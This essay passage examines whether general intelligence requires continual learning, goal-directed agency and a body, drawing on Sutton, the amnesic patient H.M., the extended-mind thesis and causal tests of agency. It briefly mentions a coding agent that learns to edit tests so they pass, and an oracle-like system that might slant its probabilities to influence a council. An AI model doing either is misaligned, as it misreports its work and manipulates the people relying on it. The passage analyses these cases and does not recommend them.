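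A learner with little memory can benefit from continuing to learn even if the world's rules never change. Suppose that every year customers want ten umbrellas a day for half the year and two a day for the other half, and that a stallholder can remember only one number to use as a forecast. A fixed forecast of six will be wrong by four every day. If the stallholder instead replaces the number each evening with that day's demand, the forecast will be wrong only on the two days a year when demand changes. It will be off by eight on each of those days, an average error of about 0.04 a day.

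If the stallholder had a calendar and room to store two numbers, and demand always changed on the same dates, the forecast would never be wrong and there would be nothing more to learn. The stallholder needed to keep learning because of the small memory. Continual learning is therefore a practical need for an agent much smaller than its world, whereas a definition of intelligence has to apply to agents of any size.

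Javed and Sutton's supporters can reply that every real agent is small compared with its world. Better computers may not change this, since that world also contains other people and their better computers. If so, no real system could stay broadly competent for long without continual learning. This would be an important fact about intelligence even if continual learning were not part of the definition. It would also mean that a long enough performance test already tests for continual learning.

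Human-level general intelligence doesn't require the best response to everything, so how long the test must be is a separate question. A model with fixed weights has absorbed far more text than any person could read, and its knowledge may well be enough for an hour's work on almost any subject. The hypothesis also implies only that stored answers run out, and a system may still have stored methods for finding new ones. For example, the neural network that Lampinen and colleagues trained to experiment could, without further training, work out causes it had never encountered. But over three months of bookkeeping, an assistant makes thousands of small discoveries and has to keep them somewhere. The argument best supports the need to retain what a system learns, whether in its weights or in a file.

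David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton make a related case in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) summarises the essay as a call for systems that learn from their own interactions and observations, not only from human data. Silver and Sutton want agents to operate in long streams of experience instead of short, separate conversations. One of their examples is a health assistant that tracks someone's sleep, exercise and diet for months and adapts its advice.

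"Welcome to the Era of Experience" makes a claim about how to build more capable systems, and learning from experience need not continue after release. The paper cites AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with proof-checking software. AlphaProof gained this experience during training. An agent could learn everything it knows this way and still have fixed weights once people start using it.

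### Whether training is more like evolution or childhood

In *Nature*, Chen and colleagues answer a different objection, that language models need far more data than a child does to learn. They say the comparison ignores "billions of years of evolutionary 'pre-training'", which gave people useful built-in assumptions. Their reply concerns how efficiently a system learns, which matters for Chollet's definition, but it doesn't settle whether a general intelligence has to keep learning.

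Comparing training to evolution may even strengthen the case for continual learning. Buckman points out in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that neural networks have separate phases of training and use, while people do not. If training is a model's evolution, then a newly released model is like a newborn child, and a model whose weights never change again does hardly any of what we would call learning in a person.

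Others think training is more like childhood than evolution. In a discussion of *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent*, one participant argues that the comparison to evolution fails because the human genome holds perhaps a hundred megabytes at most, so people must acquire something like 99.9% of what they know during their lives. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that a teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours is building on many years of other experience. On this view, a released model resembles an adult who learned a great deal and then stopped learning.

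### The patient who could not form new memories

Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until he died in 2008, could form hardly any lasting memories of new facts or events after brain surgery at age 27. In that operation, in 1953, the surgeon William Scoville removed parts of both sides of Molaison's brain, including much of the hippocampus, to treat severe epilepsy.

Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in *Loss of Recent Memory after Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (1957) that his IQ was 104 before the operation and 112 in 1955. But he scored 67 on a memory test with an average score of 100. He had been talking to another doctor just before the examination, yet denied that anyone had spoken to him.

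H.M. could still hold information in mind for as long as he kept attending to it, which is a good human parallel to in-context learning. When Milner once asked him to remember the number 584, he did so for about fifteen minutes by repeatedly working through a scheme for adding and subtracting the digits. A minute or so after he stopped, he had forgotten the number, the scheme and that she had asked.

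He could also learn some things permanently. Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. His mistakes decreased over three days of practice, although each day he had no memory of doing it before. Years later he could draw the floor plan of the house he had moved to after the operation. So he is not a pure case of general intelligence without continual learning, and someone who thinks continual learning is required can point to what he retained.

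But the kind of learning he retained does little to explain why people considered him intelligent. He seemed intelligent because he could follow a conversation, solve problems and use what he had learned before 1953. People would hardly have changed their minds if he had also failed to improve at mirror drawing. If general intelligence required retaining new facts, he lost it in the operation, which is hard to believe of someone with an IQ of 112. The ten-ability definition from Hendrycks and colleagues implies that he did, because nobody can get full marks on it without storing new memories.

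H.M.'s IQ score is weaker evidence of what he could do over time, because an intelligence test takes only an hour or two and hardly depends on lasting memory. Outside the laboratory, he needed other people to look after him. After six months in a job mounting cigarette lighters on display cards, he couldn't describe the place where he worked. He couldn't have kept a firm's accounts for three months, even if he could have answered questions about them well. His case shows that a person can be intelligent without most kinds of continual learning, but that competence depends heavily on it.

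Several writers have compared language models with such patients. Gwern Branwen does so in the essay *LLM Daydreaming*, which *They die every day* discusses. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* suggests judging how employable an agent is by imagining a person who has plenty of knowledge and skill but can't learn anything new. That person could do simple office work by consulting written instructions.

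### A model with a notebook

Suppose a model with fixed weights has a notebook that can grow without limit. After each day's work it writes down what it found out, and the next morning it reads the relevant notes. In April it checks a supplier's invoices because of a note it wrote in March. By the definition of continual learning at the start of this section, the model and notebook together have learned, because the improvement came from experience, has lasted, and required no separate training phase.

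This system's abilities are almost the reverse of H.M.'s. He became better at mirror drawing without knowing that he had practised, whereas a model can record that it has practised something a hundred times and be no better at it, unless it can put what it discovered into words. Notes work well for facts and explicit rules, such as a supplier's habits or the steps for closing the accounts, but less well for a skill like judging from the tone of an email whether a customer will pay. Even for facts, the model has to find the right note among thousands, and it can read only a limited amount at once.

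*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) examines when a model must update its weights to adapt to change. It distinguishes a new kind of task from a familiar task in which the facts have changed, and also considers agents that build up information over repeated attempts. It reports that reinforcement learning during use adapted best to changed facts but was sensitive to errors in the reward. It concludes that continual learning is not a single ability, and that external software is enough for some kinds of change but not for others. This makes it hard to maintain that storing notes outside the model is never real learning, or that it can replace all other learning.

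The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a notebook can be part of a person's mind. In their example, Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address of a museum in his notebook, while Inga remembers it. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga. It matters to their argument that Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts what it says. A memory file that the harness always supplies, and that the model relies on, comes close to meeting these conditions. This gives some reason to count the file as part of the system, though some people will object that it isn't.

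Even without a notebook, it isn't clear where a software system ends. A commenter at Leiter Reports asked what "it" refers to when people call a language model intelligent, and saw no natural line between GPT-4 and GPT-5 or between two people's conversations with the same model. Natangelo (2025), a doctor at the University of Milan, proposes testing whether a model remains the same conversation partner over time, because it reconstructs its context every time it runs. The tests would check, for example, whether the model keeps its goals and corrects itself without help.

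Whether an AI system learns continually depends on what we count as the system, and there are at least four options. The weights alone learn nothing after training. A model in a single conversation learns until the conversation ends. A product that combines the weights, a harness and one user's memory file can learn for years. The developer's whole service, including the people who train the next version, also learns, but the developer does much of that learning.

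None of these boundaries is the only correct one, but the same one should be used throughout an argument. If a company reports a model's high test score achieved with tools and saved notes, it is unfair to exclude the notes when someone asks whether that system can learn. It is equally unfair to praise a product for its memory and then credit the ability to the weights. (The choice of harness made a large difference to Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3.) Similarly, a firm assessing its bookkeeper allows the use of the ledger, but would object if a colleague had secretly written all the entries.

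The same test applies to a model's notes. The learning belongs to the model and its file if the model chooses what to write, finds it later and acts on it correctly, but a person who decides what to record and reminds the model to use it does much of the learning. Greg Brockman is therefore right, as far as the definition goes, that the location of memory is one of the "details", but in practice the location affects what the system can learn.

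### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Changing a model's weights may have advantages, but one obstacle to training it on every conversation is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this in 1989 by teaching a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. After a single round of practice at adding two, it could no longer add one reliably.

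This happens because the same weights serve many purposes. Suppose a program predicts that companies take a + b days to pay and that private customers take b days. At first both a and b are 10, and the prediction of 20 days for companies is right. The program then trains only on private customers, who now take 14 days. Training raises b to 14, which also raises the prediction for companies to 24, although they still take 20. Lowering a to 6 would make both predictions right, but nothing in the new data affects a.

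Mixing old examples with the new ones would fix this, because training would then also correct errors in the program's predictions for companies. Other remedies protect the weights that matter most for old tasks, or put new learning into a small set of extra weights. None of these remedies has ended the problem. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites new work on forgetting in language models, including a finding that evolutionary training methods also cause it.

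Loss of plasticity is the opposite failure, in which a network that has trained for a long time becomes worse at learning anything new. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated it in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (*Nature*, 2024) by training a network to tell apart two kinds of object in photographs, then another two, and so on. It reached 89% accuracy on an early pair but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as good as a much simpler network with a single layer of weights. Over time, many of its internal units stopped responding to anything, and some weights grew very large.

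Dohare and colleagues avoided the decline by continually resetting a small proportion of the least useful units to random values. Their results showed that ordinary training methods can't run forever. However, their networks were much smaller than today's language models and were trained differently, so we can't use the figures to estimate how quickly a current model would lose plasticity. Both problems make continual learning hard to build, which is why developers separate training from use, but they have no bearing on whether general intelligence requires it.

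### What systems learn from use in late 2026

The main chatbots mostly remember by storing text instead of changing their weights. QOSHE's *AI Doesn't Remember You* (2026) describes chatbot memory as fragments of past sessions that the model reads again as if for the first time. According to the article, only 38% of what ChatGPT's memory had stored met basic standards of security, accuracy and relevance. An assistant with this kind of memory may remember a supplier's name but forget the duplicate bills.

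Some companies retrain their models so often that the process differs from continual learning only in degree. In September 2025, the company behind the coding tool Cursor described training the model that suggests a programmer's next edit on records of which suggestions people accepted. It needed only one and a half to two hours to release a new version and collect data for the next, so the model's weights reflected what users had done earlier the same day. But every user got the same new version, so this method is better at learning what programmers generally want than at learning the habits of one firm.

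Researchers have also developed many ways to change a model's weights during use, usually called "test-time training". The July 2026 survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* found 87 papers on the subject and describes three approaches. In one, the system creates a small training exercise for the question it has just received, which can correct mistakes that further reasoning with fixed weights can't. Another turns the model's reasoning, which systems normally discard, into small lasting memories. A third gives the model periods of "sleep" in which it transfers what it has learned in context into its weights.

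*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, describes a model that reads a passage and writes study notes about it. A training program then updates the model's weights using those notes. Afterwards the model answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it again, compared with about 33% before. But when it studied one passage after another, its answers about the earlier ones gradually got worse, so catastrophic forgetting was still a problem.

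Work published since then combines the different kinds of learning. *Microfitting* (November 2026) saves the results of test-time training for the system to reuse. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (November 2026) compares adapting in context, in weights and in both. It finds that reinforcement learning can improve how agents use their saved experience, and recommends studying the two methods together. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) proposes behavioural tests of claims that test-time training gives a model memory. A model that gets better at predicting a text, as measured by perplexity, can't necessarily use the information in it.

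These methods show that weights can change usefully after release, but not yet that a general-purpose system can keep learning this way for months. Levandowski, D'Eramo and colleagues (2026), including Javed and Sutton, still spoke of "the hope of one day, enabling test-time learning" when they announced an August workshop, *RL in Big Worlds*. They are interested in agents that learn under tight limits while seeing only a small part of a large world, which is much harder than storing notes or studying one passage.

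Developers also have a reason to keep weights fixed that has little to do with algorithms. People run safety reviews and benchmarks on a model, and test the software that depends on it, both before and after release. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning in deployed models is losing the certification these checks provide, because the results apply only to one particular set of weights. It proposes a way to restrict updates so that the released file stays the same. Of the eight steps in its argument, one is a proof, six are measurements and the last is still open.

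A company might therefore switch off a model's ability to learn from use to keep its safety tests valid. If general intelligence required continual learning, the model would lose its general intelligence when learning was switched off and regain it when learning was switched back on an hour later, even if it did exactly the same work in that hour as it would have done with learning on. It seems more natural to say that the model was equally intelligent throughout, but would become less and less competent at its job if learning stayed off for a year.

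## Agency and goals

A model can still act after its learning is switched off. But Sutton thinks a language model lacks a goal from the start, and he told Patel that having a goal is "the essence of intelligence". Whether he is right depends partly on what it takes to have a goal.

### Three grades of agency

People use the word "agency" for at least three things, each more demanding than the one before:

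- **Acting in a loop.** The system observes its environment, acts on it and observes again.
- **Pursuing a goal over time.** The system keeps choosing actions that bring some result closer, and changes course when something gets in the way.
- **Setting its own goals.** The system decides what to pursue, and not only how to reach a result that somebody else has chosen.

A bookkeeper who answers letters as they arrive is acting in a loop. A bookkeeper who chases a late payment by email, then by phone, then through a solicitor is pursuing a goal. One who decides to quit accounting and open a bakery has set a new goal.

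Companies that sell AI agents usually use the term for systems that pursue goals their customers supply. OpenAI's definition, quoted by Lassiter and Bent (2026) in *Defining AI Agents*, is "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition emphasizes that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. Lassiter and Bent find no standard definition, so researchers may use "agent" both for a program that calls a tool and for one that works towards an objective in many steps. Philosophers often mean something stronger. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) divides agency into levels and notes that discussions of morality and free will usually assume a level that science has not formally defined.

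Three grades are a simplification. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, prefer to describe agency as a profile of seven capacities that come in degrees: representing the environment, having goals, expecting results, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a place to settle on a reef, but can't plan. A robot vacuum cleaner can learn the layout of a room. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that both are agents, provided we remember how limited they are.

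### Three accounts of what an agent is

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), work from cases where something is missing. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from the person's own body but serve no purpose of theirs. A kitten that its mother pulls close to keep warm gets what it needs, but the mother does the acting. A bacterium that swims towards food is an agent, because it meets three requirements:

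- Individuality: it marks itself off from its surroundings, so nobody else has to decide where it begins and ends.
- Interactional asymmetry: it is the source of what it does.
- Normativity: it regulates what it does by norms of its own, and can succeed or fail by them.

Being the source of an action doesn't mean supplying the energy for it. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who slips off it fall in the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues describe the difference with three equations:

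dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

Here S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The equations for S and E have the same form, so we can't tell from them which one is acting. In the equation for p, the system also changes some of those conditions during some period T. The diver does this by jumping, which replaces solid ground with free fall.

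In the full definition, an agent is a network of interdependent processes, each of which would run down in isolation. The agent adjusts how it interacts with its environment in ways that help sustain the network. A living cell is the clearest example, but the definition doesn't require life. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that social habits or patterns of brain activity might also form such networks.

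In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) ask whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects, regardless of whether it maintains itself. A rock of just the right size can block a pipe perfectly, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that learns its customers have become more price-sensitive will probably change its prices.

The main example is a mouse on the middle square of three, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9.

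P(cheese | do(go right)) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

P(cheese | do(go left)) = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

The mouse should go right. If somebody now puts the cheese on the right only one time in ten, and the mouse can find this out, the two figures swap and it should go left. It should also go left if the ice gets so bad that it slips three times out of four.

Further experiments reveal the mouse's goal. If getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse will stop adapting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese. If its choice no longer affects where it ends up, it will stop adapting to the location of the cheese as well. Its earlier behaviour was therefore a response to what its choice would cause.

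By this test, a thermostat is not an agent. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that the process of training a system by reinforcement learning is an agent, but the finished system usually isn't, because it no longer adapts.

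That verdict fits a simple game-playing program better than a language model. People pass the test because they usually change what they do when told that their actions now have different effects. A coding agent will also usually stop using a command when told that the command now deletes files instead of copying them, although the agent's weights stay the same. Whether it has adapted its "policy" depends on whether "policy" means what it does in this situation or the fixed rule that turns everything it has read into an action. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes a related criticism. The method in *Discovering Agents* treats some variables as "mechanisms", which control how the others depend on each other, but leaves open what makes a variable a mechanism. Researchers can draw essentially the same causal model with or without mechanisms, and the method finds an agent only in the version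 that has them.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every account of agency runs into choices of this sort. They divide agency into four properties, and hold that we can't judge any of them without first making a commitment that the system itself doesn't settle:

- A boundary. When a person pokes at something with a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the environment.
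- Being the source of action. The answer depends on which causes we include in our description.
- A goal. We could say that a broken thermostat which always gives the same output has the goal of giving that output. We could even say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill.
- Adaptation. A fixed rule that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

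Mathematically, a system's behaviour is not enough to determine what reward it is seeking. A reward of zero for everything always fits the behaviour, because then no action is worse than any other. To rule this out, we have to add a principle, such as preferring goals that make the behaviour easier to explain.

Abel and colleagues call these commitments arbitrary, but their argument is philosophical, not a formal proof. Even if they are right, agency may still be real. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it from the train or the platform, but once we have chosen, there is only one correct answer. Some choices are also more useful than others. Describing a working thermostat as keeping the room at 20° helps us predict what it will do when someone opens a window, whereas describing the rock as wanting to roll downhill adds nothing to what we can already predict from gravity.

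The table applies the three accounts to four systems.

| System | Does it maintain itself by its own norms? | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Not without its designers | Whether keeping a set temperature is a meaningful goal |
| Chess program | No | Yes, if it works out its moves from the rules it receives | Whether winning is its goal or its programmers' |
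| Chatbot | No | Yes, if adapting within a conversation counts | Whether the system is the weights or the whole conversation |
| Coding agent in 2026 | No | Yes, if adapting within a task counts | Whether the system includes the harness |

A chess program that chooses moves by searching ahead will choose different moves if we change its rules so that bishops move like rooks. A program that has only learned which move to make in each position will keep making the same moves. The two might be equally strong at ordinary chess.

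None of the four maintains itself, because people keep the machines running. But this does not seem to matter to intelligence. Suppose a firm uses two copies of one coding agent. The first has to earn the money for its own servers or shut down, while the firm pays for the second copy's servers. The first is closer to being an agent in Barandiaran and colleagues' sense, but if both write equally good software, it would be strange to call only the first intelligent.

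### Whether anything is better without a goal

Sutton's reason for demanding goals has nothing to do with survival. He told Patel that without a goal there is "no sense of right or wrong or better or worse". The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. To be intelligent is to choose better actions over worse ones.
2. One action is better than another only in relation to a goal.
3. For a system without goals, therefore, no action is better than any other.
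4. A system without goals therefore can't be intelligent.

The weakness is in the inference from step 2 to step 3. Judging an action requires some standard, but the standard needn't be a goal of the system that acts. When a calculator gives 56 as the product of 7 and 8, the answer is correct whether or not the calculator has the goal of getting it right. A translator who works only for the fee can still translate a contract well or badly.

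Sutton himself mentions a case in which right and wrong don't come from a goal. He calls building a model of the world "an even simpler case" than learning how to act, because you predict what will happen and then see whether you were right. The predictor doesn't need to want any particular outcome.

Sutton's argument is better as an account of learning. A system that learns during use needs some way to tell how well it is doing. Sutton points out that a language model's basic set-up doesn't define the right reply to a user, so the model gets no feedback on whether its reply was right. In reinforcement learning, the right action is whatever brings reward. This is a good reason to give a learning system goals, or at least some measure of success. But it is a claim about what causes learning, and it doesn't settle whether a system that has finished learning still needs a goal to be intelligent.

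### Whether predicting the next word is a goal

Sutton said that large language models have no goals. Patel answered that they do have one, which is to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word). Sutton replied that this isn't a goal, because it doesn't change the world. Patel accepted that it isn't a goal about the external world, but Sutton would not call it a goal at all, and said that a system "just sitting there predicting" doesn't have one.

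Sutton is right about pretraining, but a better test than influence on the outside world is whether the model chooses its outputs in order to predict accurately. Someone who solves a chess problem in their head has a goal and changes nothing outside their head, and Sutton accepts that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. In pretraining, the next word is already in the text whatever the model predicts, so the training can't reward the model for steering towards words that are easy to predict. If a finished model had the goal of predicting its own text accurately, a good strategy would be to write the same word forever. Models generally continue a text as a person might, which is usually much less predictable. Developers use prediction accuracy to adjust the weights, but it doesn't follow that the model pursues it.

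Later in the interview, Patel compared pretraining to a child trying again after getting a word wrong, and called it a kind of reinforcement learning over a very short time. Sutton objected that a language model learns from examples of what to say, and that nobody supplies such examples in normal life. Patel thought that school does. Sutton called school an exception and said that squirrels don't go to school. Both points concern where a model's training signal comes from, so neither shows that the model wants to predict correctly.

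Unlike pretraining, the reinforcement learning that follows it favours outputs for their results. When a coding model trains on whether its software passes tests, its outputs affect what happens next. Engineers choose the reward, but Sutton has no grounds to object to this, since he told Patel that the reward function "is arbitrary" and might be winning at chess or, for a squirrel, getting nuts.

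The goal seems to remain when training ends and the rewards stop, although Sutton's stronger definition of intelligence, which requires a system to alter its actions to increase its reward, suggests otherwise. A chess program that learned from its wins still plays to win after its programmers have stopped training it, and if its opponent blocks one attack, it starts another. A finished coding agent behaves similarly. When a test fails, it reads the error message, changes the code and runs the test again, and if a tool is missing, it looks for a substitute. The agent is pursuing a goal over time, and describing it as trying to get the tests to pass helps to predict what it will do.

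Training may still give an agent a different goal from the one its developers intended. The goals "fix the fault" and "make the tests pass" lead to the same behaviour until the agent discovers that it can edit the tests. This is a practical example of the problem Abel and colleagues raise about inferring goals from behaviour. We are unsure which goal the agent has, but we attribute a goal to it in either case.

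### The oracle

In *Nature*, Chen and colleagues accept that language models don't form goals or start anything on their own, but deny that intelligence requires either. They compare the models to the oracle at Delphi, which they treat as giving accurate answers, but only when asked.

Most people would call an oracle intelligent if it could soundly answer any question about medicine, law or engineering, even if it stayed silent until asked. They would say the same of a human expert who never volunteered an opinion.

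However, the oracle lacks only some kinds of agency. In a conversation it receives a question, answers and receives another, so it acts in a loop. Hard questions may also require it to pursue a goal before it answers. If a visitor asks for a proof that nobody has found, the oracle has to choose a method, notice if it isn't working and try another, perhaps for days. If we told it that a step was invalid, it would try a different approach, much as the mouse takes a different route when the cheese moves. An oracle that answers only by a fixed procedure, as in long multiplication, would not make these choices, but a fixed procedure probably couldn't handle every kind of question.

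The example is therefore a good argument against requiring a system to set its own goals, but it doesn't show that a system could be generally intelligent without being able to pursue a goal that someone gives it.

### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined beings with even less scope for action, called the Weather Watchers. They are rooted to the ground and take a great interest in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, beliefs and desires, but they can't behave in any way and aren't disposed to.

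Strawson was arguing against the theory that to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to get it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the most widely held theory of desire. A Weather Watcher longs for sunshine but can do nothing to bring it about, so if the longing is a real desire, the theory is false. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks the story succeeds, but finds little argument for Strawson's further claim that desire is essentially connected with feeling.

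Defenders of the theory can reply that the Watchers have no desires, because nobody can desire something they can do nothing about. They can also say that the Watchers have a disposition to act, since they would bring about sunshine if they were able to. Milligan objects in *Whimsical Desires* that if we describe a disposition's triggering conditions this broadly, anyone who desires anything will automatically have the disposition, which would protect the theory from counterexamples but make it nearly uninformative.

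Attributing intelligence to the Watchers is easier than attributing desires to them. Suppose a Watcher notices that a certain kind of cloud comes before hail, works out why, and correctly expects hail tomorrow. This description is coherent, although nobody else could ever find out about the reasoning, so it couldn't serve as evidence. The Watcher seems to understand something about the weather. If so, intelligence doesn't require acting on the world, even as part of a loop.

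The Watcher may still be acting in its mind, for instance by deciding to think about the clouds instead of the wind. How much it acts in this way depends on what counts as a mental action. Strawson takes the unusual view that very little thinking is action, as Seli (2017) explains in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*. On his view, we can will something and prepare the mind, for example by concentrating on a problem, but then the thoughts either come or don't. Even reaching a decision by reasoning is "really just reflex", according to a passage that Wu quotes in *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*. Christopher Peacocke, by contrast, counts judging, deciding, calculating and reasoning as actions. Carruthers argues in *Mental actions* that even letting the mind wander is more like an action than it seems.

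Strawson supports this view partly by saying that thinking feels to him mostly like waiting. Seli replies that believing the theory may cause the feeling. In one experiment, people who had read essays against free will showed less of the usual tendency to perceive an action and its effect as close together in time, which psychologists use as a sign of feeling in control. Seli also thinks Strawson sets the standard for action too high. We can't directly produce the answer to a problem and have to do something else to get it, such as concentrating. But Seli argues that we don't directly control willing or concentrating either, so by that standard they wouldn't be actions.

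On Peacocke's view, the Watchers do a great deal, so their forecasting is not an example of intelligence without agency. On Strawson's view, most of their reasoning happens to them, though they can still set their minds to a problem. We could remove even that ability and imagine a Watcher to whom questions about the weather simply occur, followed by good answers. Solutions sometimes come to people in the shower, and we don't think less of a solution because the person wasn't trying to find it. It is harder to imagine someone getting through a long chain of reasoning this way, since something has to keep their thoughts on the subject, but that could be a habit of mind they didn't choose.

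### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a practical design for a similar system in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They want to avoid the dangers of very capable AI agents by building a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting on it. One part would generate theories to explain data. Another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities to avoid overconfidence. People could use it for research, or to check whether an action that an AI agent proposes is safe.

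Narrow systems of this sort already exist. Chai and Railton point out that people don't usually regard AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, as an agent, because it only makes predictions. A Scientist AI would have to do the same for every kind of question. There are far more possible theories than any computer can examine, so the AI would need a way to choose which to consider and when to stop. This might bring back the agency that the design is supposed to leave out.

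*Discovering Agents* suggests a way to separate agency in choosing theories from agency in the outside world. Suppose an engineer asks a Scientist AI how likely a bridge is to collapse, and the answer will decide whether the council cancels a contract. The probability should be the same whatever the council does with it. If the system would change its answer to save the contract, it is trying to influence the council, and by Kenton and colleagues' test it is an agent. When choosing theories, however, a good system does adapt to the effects of its own calculations, because it switches to another line of calculation if one stops producing useful results. We can therefore call the component that chooses theories an agent if we draw the boundary around that component, and say that the whole system isn't one because it doesn't steer anything outside itself.

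The Scientist AI design is coherent on this understanding, and keeping any steering inside the system matters for safety. But, like the oracle, it is a poor example of intelligence that pursues no goals at all. It could also easily be made part of an agent with a goal, without being changed itself. A short program could query it for the action most likely to raise a firm's profits, carry out that action, report the result back to it and repeat.

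### Which kind of agency general intelligence needs

That conversion suggests a way to decide how much of agency belongs to intelligence. If adding a loop and an instruction is enough to make a system do three months of good bookkeeping, the system must already have been able to plan, judge results and recover from mistakes. The additions give it something to do but hardly make it more intelligent. If the system instead wanders off the task, forgets why it started or repeats an action that has failed, the loop has exposed a lack of competence.

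The arguments are therefore good reasons to require the *ability* to pursue a goal over time, at least for human-level general intelligence, since so much of what people can do takes many steps. McCarthy's definition requires only this ability. The Weather Watchers are still a reason not to include outward action in the definition, because they might plan and reason well about a world they can't affect. A generally intelligent system also doesn't have to be pursuing a goal all the time, just as a bookkeeper is no less intelligent while on holiday with no plans. Anyone who judges intelligence by performance can accept all this, because a test made up of long tasks would measure the ability directly.

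Chai and Railton would give agency a larger role. They argue that intelligence evolved together with agency, because animals that acted could learn from the difference between what they expected and what happened. They also cite AlphaZero, a program that became a champion at chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers found that it improved as they removed human input. The evolutionary argument and AlphaZero are both good evidence that acting helps produce intelligence. But Chai and Railton add that adjusting to such feedback is part of what makes a capacity to solve problems a system's own, rather than the result of chance or outside control. This is closer to a claim that agency is part of intelligence, and it is less convincing. An oracle that worked out a proof by itself would have solved the problem, even if it had stopped learning from its mistakes.

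No argument here supports the claim that general intelligence requires setting one's own goals. An employee who spends a whole career on other people's projects may be brilliant. A bookkeeper who follows up on a late payment without being asked shows initiative, but is still pursuing a goal that came with the job.

Today's chatbots and coding agents all act in a loop. Coding agents also pursue goals over time, though unevenly. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem worked on it for days, but in the failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, agents often ignored evidence that they were wrong. Chai and Railton say in a paper they updated in July 2026 that people still mostly set AI systems' goals, while the systems form their own sub-goals and plans.

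If an engineer told a coding agent to choose a project for itself, it would probably pick one and start work. It is hard to say whether the goal would then be the agent's own. The engineer told it to choose, and its training shaped what it chose, but evolution and upbringing also shaped what people want. Barandiaran and colleagues would look for a goal that the system must meet to keep itself going, which a bacterium has and the agent doesn't. But most people who ask whether an AI system sets its own goals probably want to know whether it can examine its goals and give them up for reasons of its own.

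## Bodies and contact with the world

Some researchers would add a fourth condition, a body. They think a system that has never seen, touched or moved anything can't know what its words are about, or can't become generally intelligent at all. Others reply that a system needs some contact with the world, but a body is only one way to get it.

### Embodiment, grounding and interaction

The dispute involves three different things:

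- **Embodiment** is having a body with which to sense and act in physical space.
- **Grounding** is the connection between a system's symbols or internal states and the things they are about.
- **Interaction** is acting on an environment and getting back results that depend on the action.

A robot that sorts parcels has a body, interacts with the world and connects symbols to real things. A coding agent has no body, but it interacts with files and programs, and the file names it writes refer to actual files. A program that labels photographs connects the word "zebra" with zebras but doesn't act on anything. A person completely paralysed by a stroke still has a body and knows what words mean, but can hardly interact with the world.

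Researchers define embodiment differently. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) defines it as spatial presence in the physical world, which excludes a character in a video game. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) includes simulated systems that sense their surroundings and act on them, and *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023) also includes virtual environments. Two people could therefore agree that a general intelligence might exist entirely inside a simulation but disagree about whether it would need a body.

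### Words without a world

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. An English speaker might just manage it by drawing on English and knowledge of the world, much as scholars have deciphered ancient languages. Someone with no first language would go from one meaningless string of characters to another forever. Harnad thought that a computer which manipulates symbols purely by their shape is in the same position, and that its output has meaning only for the people who read it.

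In Harnad's solution, a system first forms internal copies of the patterns that objects cast on its sensors, which let it tell one horse from another. It then learns which features distinguish horses from everything else, and attaches the word "horse" to whatever has those features. Only some words need this direct connection to the senses, because others can be defined in terms of them. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, but has never seen a zebra, can learn that a zebra is a horse with stripes and identify one at first sight.

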